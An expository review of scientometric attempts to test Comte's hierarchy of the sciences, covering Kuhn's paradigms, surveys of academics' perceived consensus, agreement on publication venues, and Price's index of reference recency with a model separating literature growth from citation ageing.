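# Scientometric measures of consensus and the hierarchy of the sciences

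## What does it mean to call one science harder than another?

The hierarchy of the sciences is the claim that fields can be ranked, from the physical sciences through the biological to the social sciences, by how far data and theory settle the questions that researchers ask. People call the fields at the top "hard" and those at the bottom "soft". The claim is nearly two hundred years old. Since the 1960s, researchers in scientometrics, the quantitative study of scientific publications and the people who write them, have tried to test it using counts. Most of these counts are meant to reflect consensus, which is agreement among a field's researchers on which theories, methods and findings are sound and which problems matter.

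"Hard" in this sense means firm and has little to do with difficulty, though the two meanings are easily confused. Scientific American's *The Really Hard Science* grants that differential equations are difficult, but points out that physicists can isolate and test their variables far more easily than anyone can isolate what goes on in an ecosystem or a brain. By this measure of difficulty, the usual ranking is reversed. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because defenders of the hierarchy attribute the less firm findings of social science to the same complexity that makes it so difficult.

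### Comte's order

The ranking goes back to the French philosopher Auguste Comte (1798–1857), who set it out in lectures that he published in six volumes between 1830 and 1842. In *The Positive Philosophy of Auguste Comte*, Harriet Martineau's condensed English version, Comte says that the six fundamental sciences can be arranged in 720 different orders, only one of which can be right.

Comte ordered the sciences by starting with the simplest phenomena. He argued that these are also the most general, because whatever occurs in the most cases must depend least on the particulars of any one case. Gravitation acts on planets and on everything that happens on Earth. Chemical reactions are subject to weight, heat and electricity and add something of their own, so chemistry depends on physics but not the reverse. Living bodies have all the properties of inorganic matter, plus vital processes. Societies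 consist of living individuals, so they are subject to the laws of the individual body, and also to the influence that people have on one another and that each generation has on the next. Along this series, phenomena become less general and more complex, and each science needs the laws of those before it. The resulting order is mathematics, astronomy, physics, chemistry, physiology (roughly what is now biology) and "social physics", which Comte later renamed sociology. Mathematics comes first because geometrical and mechanical facts are the most general of all, and because the other sciences use it as their instrument.

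According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Auguste Comte*, Comte thought that a higher science depends on the lower one but cannot be reduced to it, and that each science has had to resist being absorbed by its predecessor.

Comte argued that knowledge becomes less exact as one moves from astronomy towards the study of society, and that the scope for mathematical analysis shrinks in proportion, which resembles the modern idea of hardness. But he warned against confusing precision with certainty. For example, the claim that the angles of a triangle add up to three right angles is precise but absurd, while the claim that every man will die is certain but vague about the details.

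The other half of Comte's system is the law of three stages, which describes how every branch of knowledge develops over time. In the theological stage, people explain events by the acts of supernatural beings. In the metaphysical stage, they replace these beings with abstract forces. In the positive, or scientific, stage, they give up the search for ultimate causes and look for laws, by which Comte meant constant relations of succession and resemblance between phenomena. Simple, general and independent branches reach the positive stage first. Astronomy led, followed by physics, chemistry and physiology. The study of society had not yet reached this stage, and Comte intended his own work to bring it there.

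So the hierarchy combines a claim about subject matter with a claim about age. Comte had no need to separate them, since he thought sciences of more complex phenomena develop later. He also thought sciences of remote things, such as planets, develop earlier because people study them more calmly than things that affect them closely. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Comte, Isidore Auguste Marie François Xavier*, the hierarchy ranks the sciences by how far each has advanced towards the positive stage. But Comte derived the order from the phenomena, and then offered the historical sequence as a sign that it was right.

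The two claims have different implications for the future. If sociology is less exact than physics because it started late, it should catch up. If it is less exact because societies are more complicated than planets, another century of work will improve it but may not narrow the gap. Many scholars long expected the gap to close. Sanbonmatsu, Cooley and Butner (2021) argue in *The Impact of Complexity on Methods and Findings in Psychological Science* that the social and behavioural sciences have, if anything, grown less like physics as they matured, and they attribute this to complexity.

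Comte's list of six sciences has no separate place for psychology or economics. He thought psychology hopelessly metaphysical and divided its subject between physiology and sociology. Yet psychology is one of the fields that later researchers have most often compared with physics, and economics turns out to be one of the most awkward to place. We cannot use Comte's text to decide where either belongs. According to *Comte's classification of the sciences*, an article in the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization, his rival, the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, put psychology between biology and sociology and came to doubt that the sciences form a single line at all.

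### Positivism, hard and soft, and Kuhn

Before the First World War, there were organised groups of Comte's followers from Brazil to India. His movement collapsed after the war, and the name "positivism" passed to the neopositivists, philosophers of science such as Rudolf Carnap. Thomas Kuhn and others who attacked positivism in the 1960s had Carnap in mind and seem to have known very little about Comte. Comte's ordering of the sciences nevertheless outlived his doctrine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it has held up much better than his three stages and is still the most popular of the many classifications that people have proposed.

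By then English speakers had the words "hard" and "soft" for the two ends of the hierarchy. Usage varies for borderline fields, but as the historian Shapin notes, most people call physics and mathematics hard, and sociology, anthropology and psychology soft. Other languages often distinguish the natural from the human sciences without implying that either is better.

In the 1960s the American sociologist Norman Storer asked what calling a science "hard" or "soft" implied about how scientists treat one another. He reasoned that scientists want colleagues to judge their work accurately, and that the more rigorously a field organises its knowledge, the more easily its members can give credit fairly. He linked rigour to the use of mathematics, which he thought made a science hard. He also expected colleagues in harder fields to treat one another more impersonally. To test this, he counted how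 often the footnotes in a field's journals gave authors' initials instead of their first names, and the counts supported him. Others used this kind of measure for the next half-century.

Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, gave a different reason to study how far scientists agree. In the preface to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he recalled spending a year among social scientists and being struck by their open disagreements about which problems and methods were proper. He doubted that natural scientists had better answers to such questions, but they did not seem to quarrel about them. He explained the difference by paradigms, the shared achievements, theories and methods that guide research in a mature field. Researchers who share a paradigm mostly work on the puzzles it sets, until results that do not fit accumulate and the field adopts another. A field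 that has not yet acquired a paradigm is pre-paradigmatic, and its researchers belong to competing schools. Kuhn's example was optics before Newton, when several schools disagreed about the nature of light and each writer felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Once a field has a paradigm, its textbooks cover the foundations, and researchers can write short papers for colleagues who already accept them.

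Comte had noticed the same symptom, complaining in the *Positive Philosophy* that after two thousand years psychologists were still split into a "multitude of schools", with almost as many theories as observers. But Kuhn's idea, unlike Comte's, does not require a field's subject to be simple. A field acquires a paradigm at some date, so Kuhn's idea is closer to the claim about age.

### Why researchers count signs of agreement

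Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, reviewed the definitions of hardness that philosophers and sociologists had offered and identified a shared intuition. The harder a field is, the more its scientists' decisions depend on data and theory rather than on prestige, politics, taste and other such factors, at every step from choosing a hypothesis to interpreting the results. Hardness in this sense is difficult to measure directly, because that would require knowing why each scientist accepted each result, and scientists don't reliably report their own reasons.

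Agreement is easier to measure than whether data settle questions in a field. If data do settle them, researchers should end up agreeing, and should then be able to build on each other's work without re-arguing the foundations each time. Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, observe that the many definitions of hard science all seem to converge on consensus, and they treat hardness and consensus as equivalent for measurement.

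Consensus is a convenient but imperfect sign that a science is hard. People can agree because an authority or a fashionable theory led them to expect a certain result. Fanelli gives a case from evolutionary biology: published estimates of the heritability of sexually selected traits stayed low for years, then rose suddenly after new mathematical models predicted that they should be high. A survey of the field before or after the change might have found plenty of consensus, but this would have been weak evidence that data had settled the question. Conversely, researchers in a hard field may disagree about a new result simply because the decisive evidence is not in yet. For this reason, the sociologist Stephen Cole separated a field's settled core from its research frontier.

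Even consensus has to be inferred from something countable, called an indicator. In an invented example, Ana and Ben, who study glaciers and have never met, each publish a paper in the same month that lists ten earlier works. Each entry in Ana's list is a reference made by her paper and a citation received by the earlier work. Four works appear on both lists, so each of those four has gained two citations. Two literary scholars, Carla and Dev, also publish papers with ten references each, but have none in common.

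An analyst might use the number of shared references as an indicator of consensus and conclude that glacier researchers agree more than literary scholars. This assumes that people who agree about which earlier findings matter will cite the same ones. That is plausible, but other things could produce the same numbers. Perhaps only forty papers on that kind of glacier exist, and Ana and Ben had little else to cite. Perhaps Carla and Dev agree about everything in literary theory and happen to write about different novels. Perhaps Ben's journal insists on certain references. The analyst could not distinguish these explanations from one pair of papers, and a thousand pairs would not help if the same distortion affected all of them.

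Every measure of hardness from publications, even one with better statistics, relies on an assumption that links some feature of papers to consensus. Fanelli and Glänzel expected high-consensus fields to have larger teams, because agreement on aims and methods lets people divide up the work, but they note that larger teams might just reflect more funding. They also expected shorter papers, since authors who share a background with their readers have less to justify, which makes Kuhn's point about textbooks measurable. They trusted the use of first-person pronouns least of all their indicators, because convention and journals' style rules clearly affect it.

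### Three predictions

Scientometric measures can test the hierarchy of the sciences only if some results would count against it. Fanelli and Glänzel compare the hierarchy with two rival positions, and each of the three implies a different result for any sound measure of consensus.

On the hierarchy view, consensus should fall by degrees from the physical to the biological to the social sciences. The modern version of this view keeps Comte's claim about subject matter and defines complexity by the number and variety of elements in a system and the number of interactions between them, many of them non-linear. As complexity grows, researchers find it harder to isolate what they study. Observation replaces experiment, fewer people attempt replications and fewer replications succeed, and researchers spread their effort over a greater variety of phenomena, so disputes stay open for longer. The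 two researchers behind this version acknowledge that no one has an agreed measure of complexity that could rank, say, ecology against neuroscience, so the prediction is firm only for broad groups of fields. They also put mathematics and the humanities in a secondary test, because neither has a physical subject matter to constrain its practitioners.

The second view, which Fanelli and Glänzel call "two cultures", is that one big divide separates the natural sciences from the study of human beings. Its defenders argue that consciousness, free will and culture make people a different kind of subject, which scholars should approach by interpreting what actions mean to those who perform them. The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey defended a separate science of the human mind against positivism on such grounds, while Comte had thought that founding sociology would abolish the division. If the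 two-cultures view is right, physics, chemistry and biology should have similar scores on a measure of consensus, and the social sciences should score much lower.

Others deny that the sciences form a hierarchy. They argue that disciplines study different things and produce different kinds of knowledge, so ranking them is a mistake. *Psychology's Status as a Science* is a recent example, arguing that a discipline's label does not determine which research practices are possible within it. More radical versions treat all scientific knowledge as a social construction, no different in kind from faith or politics. People who deny a hierarchy can accept that fields differ in their habits, and that sociologists, for example, may write longer papers than chemists. But they would not expect many unrelated measures to put the fields in the same order.

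Comparing physics with sociology cannot distinguish a graded hierarchy from a single divide between the natural and social sciences, because both put physics ahead. Suppose physics scores 80 on some index of consensus and sociology scores 40. A biology score near 60 would support the graded hierarchy, and one near 80 would support the divide. Much of the older research could not test this because, by Fanelli and Glänzel's account, most studies compared one or two natural sciences with one or two social sciences, usually sociology or psychology, using small samples from a few journals.

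A middling score for biology could also come from averaging two distinct groups. The field includes biochemists, whose work resembles that of chemists, and researchers who study animal behaviour, whose work can look a lot like psychology. It therefore helps to divide biology, as Fanelli and Glänzel did when they separated molecular biology and biochemistry from ecology and the study of whole plants and animals. They predicted that the harder pair would lie nearer to physics and the softer pair nearer to the social sciences.

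Biology is much less help in deciding whether a science's hardness depends on the complexity of its subject or on how long it has been a science. Comte placed biology between chemistry and sociology on both counts, so we would expect it to score halfway between physics and sociology under either explanation.

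## How do academics themselves rate their fields?

The most direct way to find out whether physicists agree with one another more than sociologists do is to ask them. Surveys don't have to infer agreement from reference lists, but they collect opinions, and the wording of the question determines what those opinions are about. Researchers have asked academics to rank a list of fields, judge how alike different subjects are, rate their own field and choose between journals. The resulting rankings place physics similarly but differ sharply on economics and computer science.

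### Ranking fields by paradigm development

For *The Structure of Scientific Fields and the Functioning of University Graduate Departments* (1972), Janice Beyer Lodahl and Gerald Gordon surveyed faculty in American graduate departments of physics, chemistry, sociology and political science. Drawing on Kuhn, they asked respondents to rank seven fields by "paradigm development", meaning how far the members of a field share beliefs about theory, methods, techniques and problems. This is close to what later writers call consensus. Respondents put physics and chemistry at the top, sociology and political science at the bottom, and biology, economics and psychology in between.

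Other surveys produced much the same ranking. Biancani writes in *A Hard Science is Good to Find* that several research teams have found one widely perceived order, from physics through chemistry, biology, medicine, psychology and economics to sociology.

Lodahl and Gordon also looked for effects of paradigm development within departments. Physicists and chemists reported more agreement with their colleagues about course content and graduate degree requirements than sociologists and political scientists did. This is better evidence of consensus than the ranking, because respondents were describing what they had seen themselves. However, it mostly concerns the settled core taught to students, not the research frontier.

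The ranking itself is weaker evidence, because a chemist who ranks political science has little to go on besides its reputation. *Paradigmaticness of Disciplines*, by Evans, Gomez and McFarland, cites Lodahl and Gordon's survey to support the claim that academics consistently give the natural sciences higher status than the social sciences. If the same answers can be used as evidence of both status and consensus, we can't tell which the respondents had in mind.

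Researchers often use these ratings to test a new indicator of hardness, by checking whether it puts fields in the order that academics expect. Passing this test shows that the indicator matches the fields' reputations, but it is evidence that the indicator measures hardness only if those reputations are deserved, and they may not be. Biancani reports that Stephen Cole reviewed seven approaches in 1983 and found no variable that reliably followed the perceived order.

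### From similarity judgements to dimensions

In *The Characteristics of Subject Matter in Different Academic Areas* (1973), Anthony Biglan asked 222 scholars at a large public university and a small private liberal arts college to judge how similar various subjects were, rather than which were hard. He then used multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique, to look for the distinctions behind their judgements.

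The technique is like drawing a map from a table of the distances between towns. A computer program represents each subject as a point and moves the points until subjects that people judge similar lie close together and those they judge different lie far apart. Biglan used a version that needs only the order of the distances. For example, it uses the fact that people find physics more like chemistry than like history, but not how much more.

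The analyst adds dimensions until another one would barely improve the fit to people's judgements. Suppose people find physics most like civil engineering, and sociology most like social work. They see somewhat less likeness between the two theoretical subjects, physics and sociology, and between the two practical ones, civil engineering and social work. They see the least between physics and social work, and between civil engineering and sociology. Four points on a line cannot fit all of these judgements, but a rectangle can. Its long sides run from natural to social subjects and its short sides from theory to practice, although the program's input included neither distinction. To name each dimension, the analyst looks at which subjects lie at its ends.

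Biglan found the same three dimensions at both campuses and called them hard–soft, pure–applied and life–nonlife. The first ran from the natural sciences and engineering to subjects such as philosophy and education. Biglan, drawing on Kuhn, thought it reflected whether a field has a single body of theory that all its members accept.

That interpretation was Biglan's own, as the scholars had judged only how similar the subjects were. They may have separated physics from philosophy because physicists share paradigms, because physicists use equations and laboratories, or because the two departments belong to different faculties. The scaling would give much the same map in each case. Biglan's study shows that academics perceive a large difference between two groups of subjects, and that this difference corresponds to the usual meaning of "hard" and "soft".

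Biglan's results have also been hard to use as a test of the hierarchy, because most later studies split each of his continuous dimensions in half and sorted subjects into eight categories. This scheme classes physics, chemistry, botany and microbiology as hard, and psychology, sociology and economics as soft. With only two levels of hardness, it cannot place biology in between, so it cannot distinguish the graded hierarchy from the two-cultures view. Some of the groupings are also strange, such as putting economics in the soft, applied, nonlife category with accounting and finance, although economists study what people do.

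Two later studies tested whether Biglan's dimensions appear in anything besides similarity judgements. Smart and Elton (1982), in *Validation of the Biglan Model*, used a national questionnaire about how American faculty spent their time, what they had published, what they wanted from a job, and their views on teaching and politics. They condensed 71 answers into four broad scores, drew 100 research-university faculty from each of Biglan's eight groups, and looked for the combinations of scores that best separated the groups. They found three, as the model predicted, but the one separating pure from applied fields accounted for 64% of the variation and the one separating hard from soft for only 31%. Faculty in hard fields were more conservative and put less emphasis on developing their students' characters. The hard–soft label therefore does predict something about the people in a field,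 but these traits don't measure how far they agree on their subject.

The other test used behaviour instead of opinions. McGrath, in *Multidimensional Mapping of Book Circulation in a University Library*, applied the same kind of scaling to library loans, comparing forty departments by the subjects of the books their students borrowed. McGrath confidently labelled one dimension hard–soft, was much less sure of labelling another pure–applied, and found a third difficult to interpret. Students don't choose library books to rank disciplines, so this result makes it less likely that the hard–soft divide exists only in academics' prejudices. But it concerns what students read, and students who read the same books may disagree about them.

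### Rating one's own field

Another approach is to ask academics about the field they know best. In *Faculty Perceptions of Their Disciplinary Cultures*, Braught, Hiller and Nelson Laird (2024) had 691 faculty members at 16 institutions rate how well statements described their own discipline, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (perfectly). Three statements concerned consensus: that there is substantial agreement about core knowledge and theories, that there are common methods for answering questions, and that scholars generally agree on which problems are important. The consensus score is the average of the three ratings.

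Physicists gave their field 8.42, chemists 8.02, biologists 7.53, psychologists 7.49, economists 7.42, political scientists 6.80 and sociologists 5.95. With medicine and political science left out, this is the same order that Biancani describes, though respondents rated only their own fields.

The middle of that order is unreliable, however. Only 0.11 points separate biology from economics, and the number of respondents per discipline ranged from one to 55, with an average of eight. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.66, so an average over eight people has a standard error of about 0.6. Samples of that size are probably large enough to distinguish physics from sociology, but not biology from psychology.

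Academics in the same discipline also gave very different ratings of how much their field agrees. Differences between disciplines accounted for only 13% of the variation in these consensus scores, and much of the rest must reflect disagreement among colleagues.

About 98% of disciplines scored above the midpoint of the scale. Faculty in the fields that Biglan's followers classify as soft averaged 7.22, against 8.03 in the hard ones. Braught and her co-authors suggest that soft fields may have become harder since the 1970s, but the format of the question could also explain their high scores. Respondents did not have to compare fields, so a philosopher and a physicist could each report "substantial agreement" and mean quite different amounts of it. Lodahl and Gordon's respondents applied one standard to all seven fields, but knew most of them only from outside.

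On average, respondents rated agreement on core knowledge higher (7.52) than agreement on which problems matter (7.01). We would expect this if researchers agree more about a field's textbook material than about its research frontier.

### Agreement about where to publish

These surveys all record what people believe about agreement or similarity. Another approach is to ask many members of a field the same question and see how far their answers match. Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences*, asking which journals and conferences are the best places to publish.

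Researchers surveyed 3,510 tenured and tenure-track faculty in 13 fields in the United States. Each respondent named a top venue, said yes or no to 20 venues that the survey software suggested, and could add others. Respondents then chose the preferable venue in pairs drawn from their own lists. They made 46 choices on average, for a total of 163,002 comparisons among 8,044 venues.

Van Buskirk and his co-authors used an algorithm called SpringRank to turn the choices into rankings. It treats each choice as a spring that pushes the preferred venue one step above the other, and finds the positions that minimize the total strain on the springs. The researchers ran it on each person's choices separately and on the pooled choices of each field, then measured agreement in two ways.

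The first measure is how well a field's ranking predicts the choices of one of its members. For each respondent, they built the field's ranking from everyone else's choices, so that the respondent's own answers could not affect the prediction, and checked how often the respondent had preferred the higher-ranked venue. The ranking predicted 79.2% of economists' choices, the highest figure for any field, and 66.5% of computer scientists', the lowest. Guessing would give 50%. The software mostly paired venues of similar rank, which are harder to choose between, so the figures would probably be higher if everyone had compared every pair.

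This measure can miss agreement on which venues belong at the top, which matters to academics. Economists speak of a "top five" group of journals, and two economists might agree on all five but rank them differently. The second measure therefore compares each respondent's top five venues with the field's top five. The agreement was 71.3% in economics and 16.4% in computer science, so an economist's list contained on average between three and four of the field's five, and a computer scientist's contained less than one.

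Only 3.3% of choices contradicted the respondent's own ranking, and this share varied little between fields, so careless answers do not explain the gap. The low response rate is a more serious concern. Fewer than 5% of the faculty in the sampling frame completed the survey, and senior faculty, men and people at prestigious universities were more likely to respond. Nonresponse would distort the comparison between fields if, for example, the economists who replied were more conventional than those who did not, and the same was not true of the computer scientists.

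Ranking the fields by agreement about venues doesn't produce even roughly the traditional order, which suggests that such agreement is not a good indicator of hardness. Chemistry, physics and biology score high, as expected, but economics scores above all three, and engineering is near the bottom with computer science and history.

Van Buskirk and colleagues measured agreement about venues, which can be higher or lower than agreement about theories. Two economists who disagree about the minimum wage may both want to publish in the *American Economic Review*, partly because departments reward papers in the top five journals. Two computer scientists may accept every result in each other's papers but send their work to different conferences because one studies security and the other programming languages. A field can therefore look divided simply because it contains many specialisms. Becher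 interviewed 221 British and American academics in twelve subject areas and was struck by the specialisms within subjects that had seemed uniform.

Faculty at more prestigious universities preferred venues that their field ranked higher, but the survey found no such link with career stage. Van Buskirk and his co-authors infer that academics acquire their preferences in training, before their first faculty job, rather than through later experience. If so, strong agreement about journals may partly reflect how a field trains its students, which is closer to the prestige side of the usual definition of hardness than to the data side.

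We can compare the two recent surveys directly for the ten fields that appear in both. The last column of the table gives the share of respondents who named their field's most popular venue when asked for a top venue where they would like to publish.

| Field | Consensus score, 0–10 (Braught and colleagues) | Named the most popular top venue (Van Buskirk and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 8.42 | 31.5% |
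| Computer science | 8.29 | 3.6% |
| Mathematics | 8.19 | 26.9% |
| Chemistry | 8.02 | 22.3% |
| Biology | 7.53 | 22.3% |
| Psychology | 7.49 | 8.6% |
| Economics | 7.42 | 41.9% |
| History | 7.11 | 34.7% |
| Sociology | 5.95 | 37.5% |
| Philosophy | 5.79 | 25.7% |

Fields whose members report more consensus are, if anything, slightly less likely to agree on a venue. Part of this comes from counting only one venue per field. Chemists look less united in the table than they are because they divided their votes almost evenly between the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*, *Science* and *Nature*. But computer scientists rated their field's consensus almost as high as physicists did, even though no venue was named by as many as 4% of them. Sociologists rated theirs second lowest of the ten fields, yet more than a third of them named the *American Sociological Review*.

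## Does citing recent work mark a hard science?

Unlike surveys, which record academics' opinions of their fields, reference lists record what they cite whenever they publish. Price's index, one of the earliest attempts to measure hardness from publications, is the percentage of references that are to work no more than five years old.

Suppose Ana, the glacier researcher in the earlier example, published her paper in 2020, and its ten references date from 1957, 1998, 2004, 2011, 2015, 2016, 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2019. Six of them appeared in 2015 or later, so her paper's index is 60%. If the literary scholar Carla also published in 2020 and two of her ten references were from 2015 or later, her paper's index is 20%.

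An analyst can measure a journal or field by pooling all its references or by calculating an index for each paper. According to Paul Wouters's thesis *The Citation Culture*, Price worked from a year's references, and Henk Moed introduced the paper-by-paper version in 1989. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose Ben's paper is a review with 90 references, 81 of them recent. Pooling his list with Ana's gives 87 recent references out of 100, or 87%, but the average of the two papers' scores is 75%. In *A citation-based cross-disciplinary study on literature aging*, Zhang and Glänzel (2017) found a similar gap in the journal *Water Environment Research*. Its pooled index for 2014 was 68%, yet fewer than a third of its papers scored above 50%, because the long reference lists were mostly recent and the short ones mostly old.

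### Price's research front

Derek de Solla Price was a physicist who became a historian of science at Yale, and in the 1960s he looked for patterns in counts of scientists, journals and papers. In a lecture that Arm (1967) published in *Journeys in Science*, Price said that science had doubled in size every 10 to 15 years for up to two centuries, with only small differences between fields. It follows that at any time, including Benjamin Franklin's, most scientists are young and about half of what they know is new.

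Price thought that science grew faster than other kinds of scholarship because of the way scientists build on one another's papers. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) described two patterns of citation. Authors draw on the whole archive of past work more or less at random, citing each old paper about once a year on average. They also cite papers from the last few years much more heavily, and these references tie the work of a hundred or so authors into a tight cluster. Price called this recent layer the research front, which is close to what Cole called the research frontier.

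The research front can serve as a sign of hardness because researchers who agree can cite last year's paper and build on it, while those still in old disputes have to return to the original works. Price suggested arranging all fields in a spectrum, from science to non-science, by the share of their citations that go to the research front. He noted that much of the technological literature would then fall on the non-scientific side. In the lecture he remarked that articles in technical magazines often have hardly any references and serve to give news rather than add to scholarship.

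Price's best illustration of a research front was the literature on N-rays, which the physicist Blondlot thought he had discovered at the start of the twentieth century. N-rays do not exist, and the apparent discovery was the product of poor laboratory controls. Griffith (1988), in *Derek Price's Puzzles*, describes how Price arranged the 200 or so papers on N-rays in order of publication and plotted a dot wherever one cited another. Apart from the occasional review, authors mostly cited the fifty most recent papers. Researchers eventually settled the question after a letter to *Nature* explained the mistake, but until then they had been building on each other's latest results much as the theory expects of hard scientists. The subject was also new, so they had little old work to cite.

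Price introduced the index in *Citation Measures of Hard Science, Soft Science, Technology, and Nonscience* (1970). According to Zhang and Glänzel, he studied 162 journals, found the highest values, between 60% and 70%, in physics and biochemistry, and concluded that the index could separate hard science, soft science and non-science. Rafsnider (1975), in *Complementarity between a Use Study and a Citation Study*, gives Price's overall figures as 52% for the natural sciences and 42% for the social sciences. The humanities are at the archival end of his scale. Wouters and Leydesdorff later calculated the index for the journal *Scientometrics*, which publishes much of this research, and got 43.0%, close to Price's figure for the social sciences.

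In their foreword to Price's 1986 collection *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield describe his hypothesis that older references indicate softer scholarship as "still on trial". Cozzens (1985), in *Using the archive*, reviewed research that followed Price's and concluded that it supported his view that the sciences differ mainly in how small groups of specialists use each other's results, and that references reveal this. But her conclusion is about groups who share a problem, and an index for a whole discipline averages over hundreds of them.

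### The growth objection

Researchers in a field that published most of its papers in the last few years will mostly cite recent papers, whether or not they agree with one another. The sociologists Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Dietrich raised this objection in the 1970s. According to Evans and colleagues' summary of their work, Price's results depended on how fast each literature was growing and did not show that some fields made discoveries faster than others.

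A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a field's output grows at a steady rate *g*. For every paper it publishes this year, it published e^(−*ga*) papers *a* years ago, where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Suppose also that researchers gradually lose interest in old papers, so that a paper's chance of attracting a citation falls with age at a steady rate *d*, and is e^(−*da*) of what it was when the paper was new. The number of references to work of age *a* is then proportional to the product of the two, e^(−(*g* + *d*)*a*). Adding up over all ages, the share of references to work more than five years old is e^(−5(*g* + *d*)), and the rest is recent:

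Price's index = 1 − e^(−5(*g* + *d*))

The growth rate and the ageing rate enter the formula only as a sum, so the index cannot tell them apart.

Suppose researchers in two fields have identical citing habits, with *d* = 0.05, meaning that a paper loses about 5% of its appeal each year. One literature doubles every 15 years, so *g* is 0.046. For every 100 papers it publishes now, it published 79 five years ago, and its index is 38%. The other doubles every two years, so *g* is 0.35. For every 100 papers it publishes now, it published only 18 five years ago, and its index is 86%. The gap between the two indexes is bigger than the one between Price's physicists and his social scientists, but it doesn't measure consensus. A fast-growing field such as machine learning should score high because of its growth alone.

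An ageing rate of 0.05 is realistic. Griffith found that citations fall by about 10% for each year of a paper's age over most of its first fifty years, and attributed roughly half of this to growth, which makes *g* and *d* both about 0.05. With these values the formula gives an index of 39%, but Griffith found that about half of all citations went to papers from the last five years. The formula's figure is too low because the newest papers attract more citations than a smooth exponential curve predicts. Price called this excess "immediacy". From citations made in 1961, he estimated that about 30% of references were in excess of what the steady growth of the literature would produce. He therefore knew that growth mattered and thought of the research front as what was left after allowing for it, but his index does not allow for it.

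The two world wars are a natural test of the growth objection, because they changed how much scientists published for reasons unrelated to how well they agreed. *Long-term variations in the aging of scientific literature* (Larivière, Archambault and Gingras, 2007) tracks the references in natural science, engineering and medical journals from 1900 to 2004. During each war, researchers published fewer papers, and their references were markedly older because there was less new work to cite. Price's index fell sharply both times, although it is unlikely that physics became a softer science during the wars and recovered a few years later.

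Larivière and colleagues conclude that the age of references is a "mechanical reflection" of how fast the literature is growing, as if authors picked papers almost at random from all existing literature. This overstates the effect of growth if Griffith is right that growth accounts for only about half of the decline in citations with age. But the wars show that growth alone can change the index substantially.

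If rapid growth is itself a sign of a hard science, subtracting growth from the index removes part of what it ought to measure. Price had something like this in mind, since he thought that the research front was what made science grow so fast. But a literature can also grow because a government funds the subject, because universities hire more people to teach it, or simply because it is new. Each of these would raise the index within a few years, even if researchers in the field agreed no more than before.

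Publishing delays also affect the index, because a manuscript's references get older while it waits at a journal. Rafsnider noted that a survey by Garvey, Lin and Nelson found waits of 6 months in the natural sciences and 12 months in the social sciences, or 10% and 20% of the five-year window. Rafsnider suggested that this difference might account for the whole ten-point gap between Price's two averages.

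That probably allows too much for the delay, but delay and growth together could explain the gap between the natural and social sciences. In the formula, a wait of half a year shortens the window from 5 years to 4.5, and a wait of a year shortens it to 4. Lengthening the natural sciences' wait to match the social sciences' would lower their index from 52% to 48%. If the natural science literature was doubling every 10 years and the social science literature every 15, the two ends of Price's range, removing this difference as well would bring the natural sciences down to 43%, one point above the social sciences. The same two adjustments would lower a physics journal's index from 65% to 57%, so physics would keep most of its lead. Price's evidence therefore supports a difference between physics and the social sciences much better than it supports one between the natural sciences in general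 and the social sciences.

### Why references have grown older

References in scientific papers have become older, although many people expected them to become more recent as science sped up. Larivière and colleagues found that the median age of references in natural science and engineering rose from about 4.5 years in 1955 to more than 7 in 2004, and in medicine from 4.5 to 5.5. Zhang and Glänzel compared 79 million references in papers from 1992 and 2014 and found that Price's index fell in 14 of the 15 broad fields in the sciences and social sciences, with chemistry the exception. As they point out, if the index still measured hardness, we would have to conclude that nearly all of science had become softer.

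Larivière and his co-authors mainly attribute the aging of references to slower growth in the number of papers. Growth slowed around the end of the 1970s, and the formula predicts that references should then get older. Online archives and search engines probably contributed by making old papers easier to find, but authors were already citing more papers between 11 and 20 years old in the 1960s, before such tools existed. James Evans argued in 2008 that researchers cited newer articles as journals went online, but Zhang and Glänzel found the reverse.

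Another reason is that reference lists have become longer. The average list grew from 20.9 references in 1992 to 36.6 in 2014. In economics, business and management it grew from 17.8 to 45.1, while the index fell from 35.5% to 22.9%. The average paper in these subjects therefore cited about 6 recent works in 1992 and about 10 in 2014, while the number of older works it cited tripled from about 11 to about 35. The index fell even though papers cited more recent work, because citations of older work grew faster. Lists may have grown because journals allowed more space or because referees asked for more thorough literature reviews.

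Physicists' use of preprints may also have affected the age of their references. Larivière and colleagues found that references in astronomy began to get younger in 1991, the year physicists began sharing papers on the online archive arXiv before publication. The same happened a few years later in nuclear and particle physics. This looks like a change in the speed of communication, not in consensus. The shift toward younger references may not have lasted, either. Zhang and Glänzel found that between 1992 and 2014, the share of particle physicists' references to papers from the same year rose from 6.5% to 9.1%, but the share to papers more than ten years old rose from 31% to 40%. The index fell from 45% to 40%.

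Researchers also disagree about what old references mean. Price took them as a sign that researchers had to keep going back to the archive. Larivière and colleagues suggest instead that the natural sciences have entered a long period of what Kuhn called normal science, in which researchers work within an accepted paradigm. On that reading, older references are a sign of *more* consensus. Both interpretations are reasonable. A chemist may cite a forty-year-old paper because its method is standard, while a sociologist may cite one because people are still arguing about it, so the age of references alone doesn't show how much consensus a field has.

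### What remains after allowing for growth

If we know a field's index and growth rate, we can rearrange the formula to estimate its ageing rate: *d* = −ln(1 − index)/5 − *g*. The table gives this estimate for nine of Zhang and Glänzel's fields, with *g* calculated from the increase in the number of papers between 1992 and 2014. A higher *d* means that researchers lose interest in old papers faster, so under Price's theory *d* should be higher in harder fields.

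| Field | Index, 1992 | Index, 2014 | Growth per year (*g*) | Ageing per year (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General and internal medicine | 45.4% | 37.9% | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| Physics | 42.2% | 34.7% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| Cell biology, genetics and related biosciences | 44.2% | 33.6% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Chemistry | 35.2% | 35.7% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| Economic and political social sciences | 37.4% | 24.6% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
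| General, regional and community social sciences | 35.5% | 26.0% | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| Biology of whole organisms and ecosystems | 33.6% | 29.2% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
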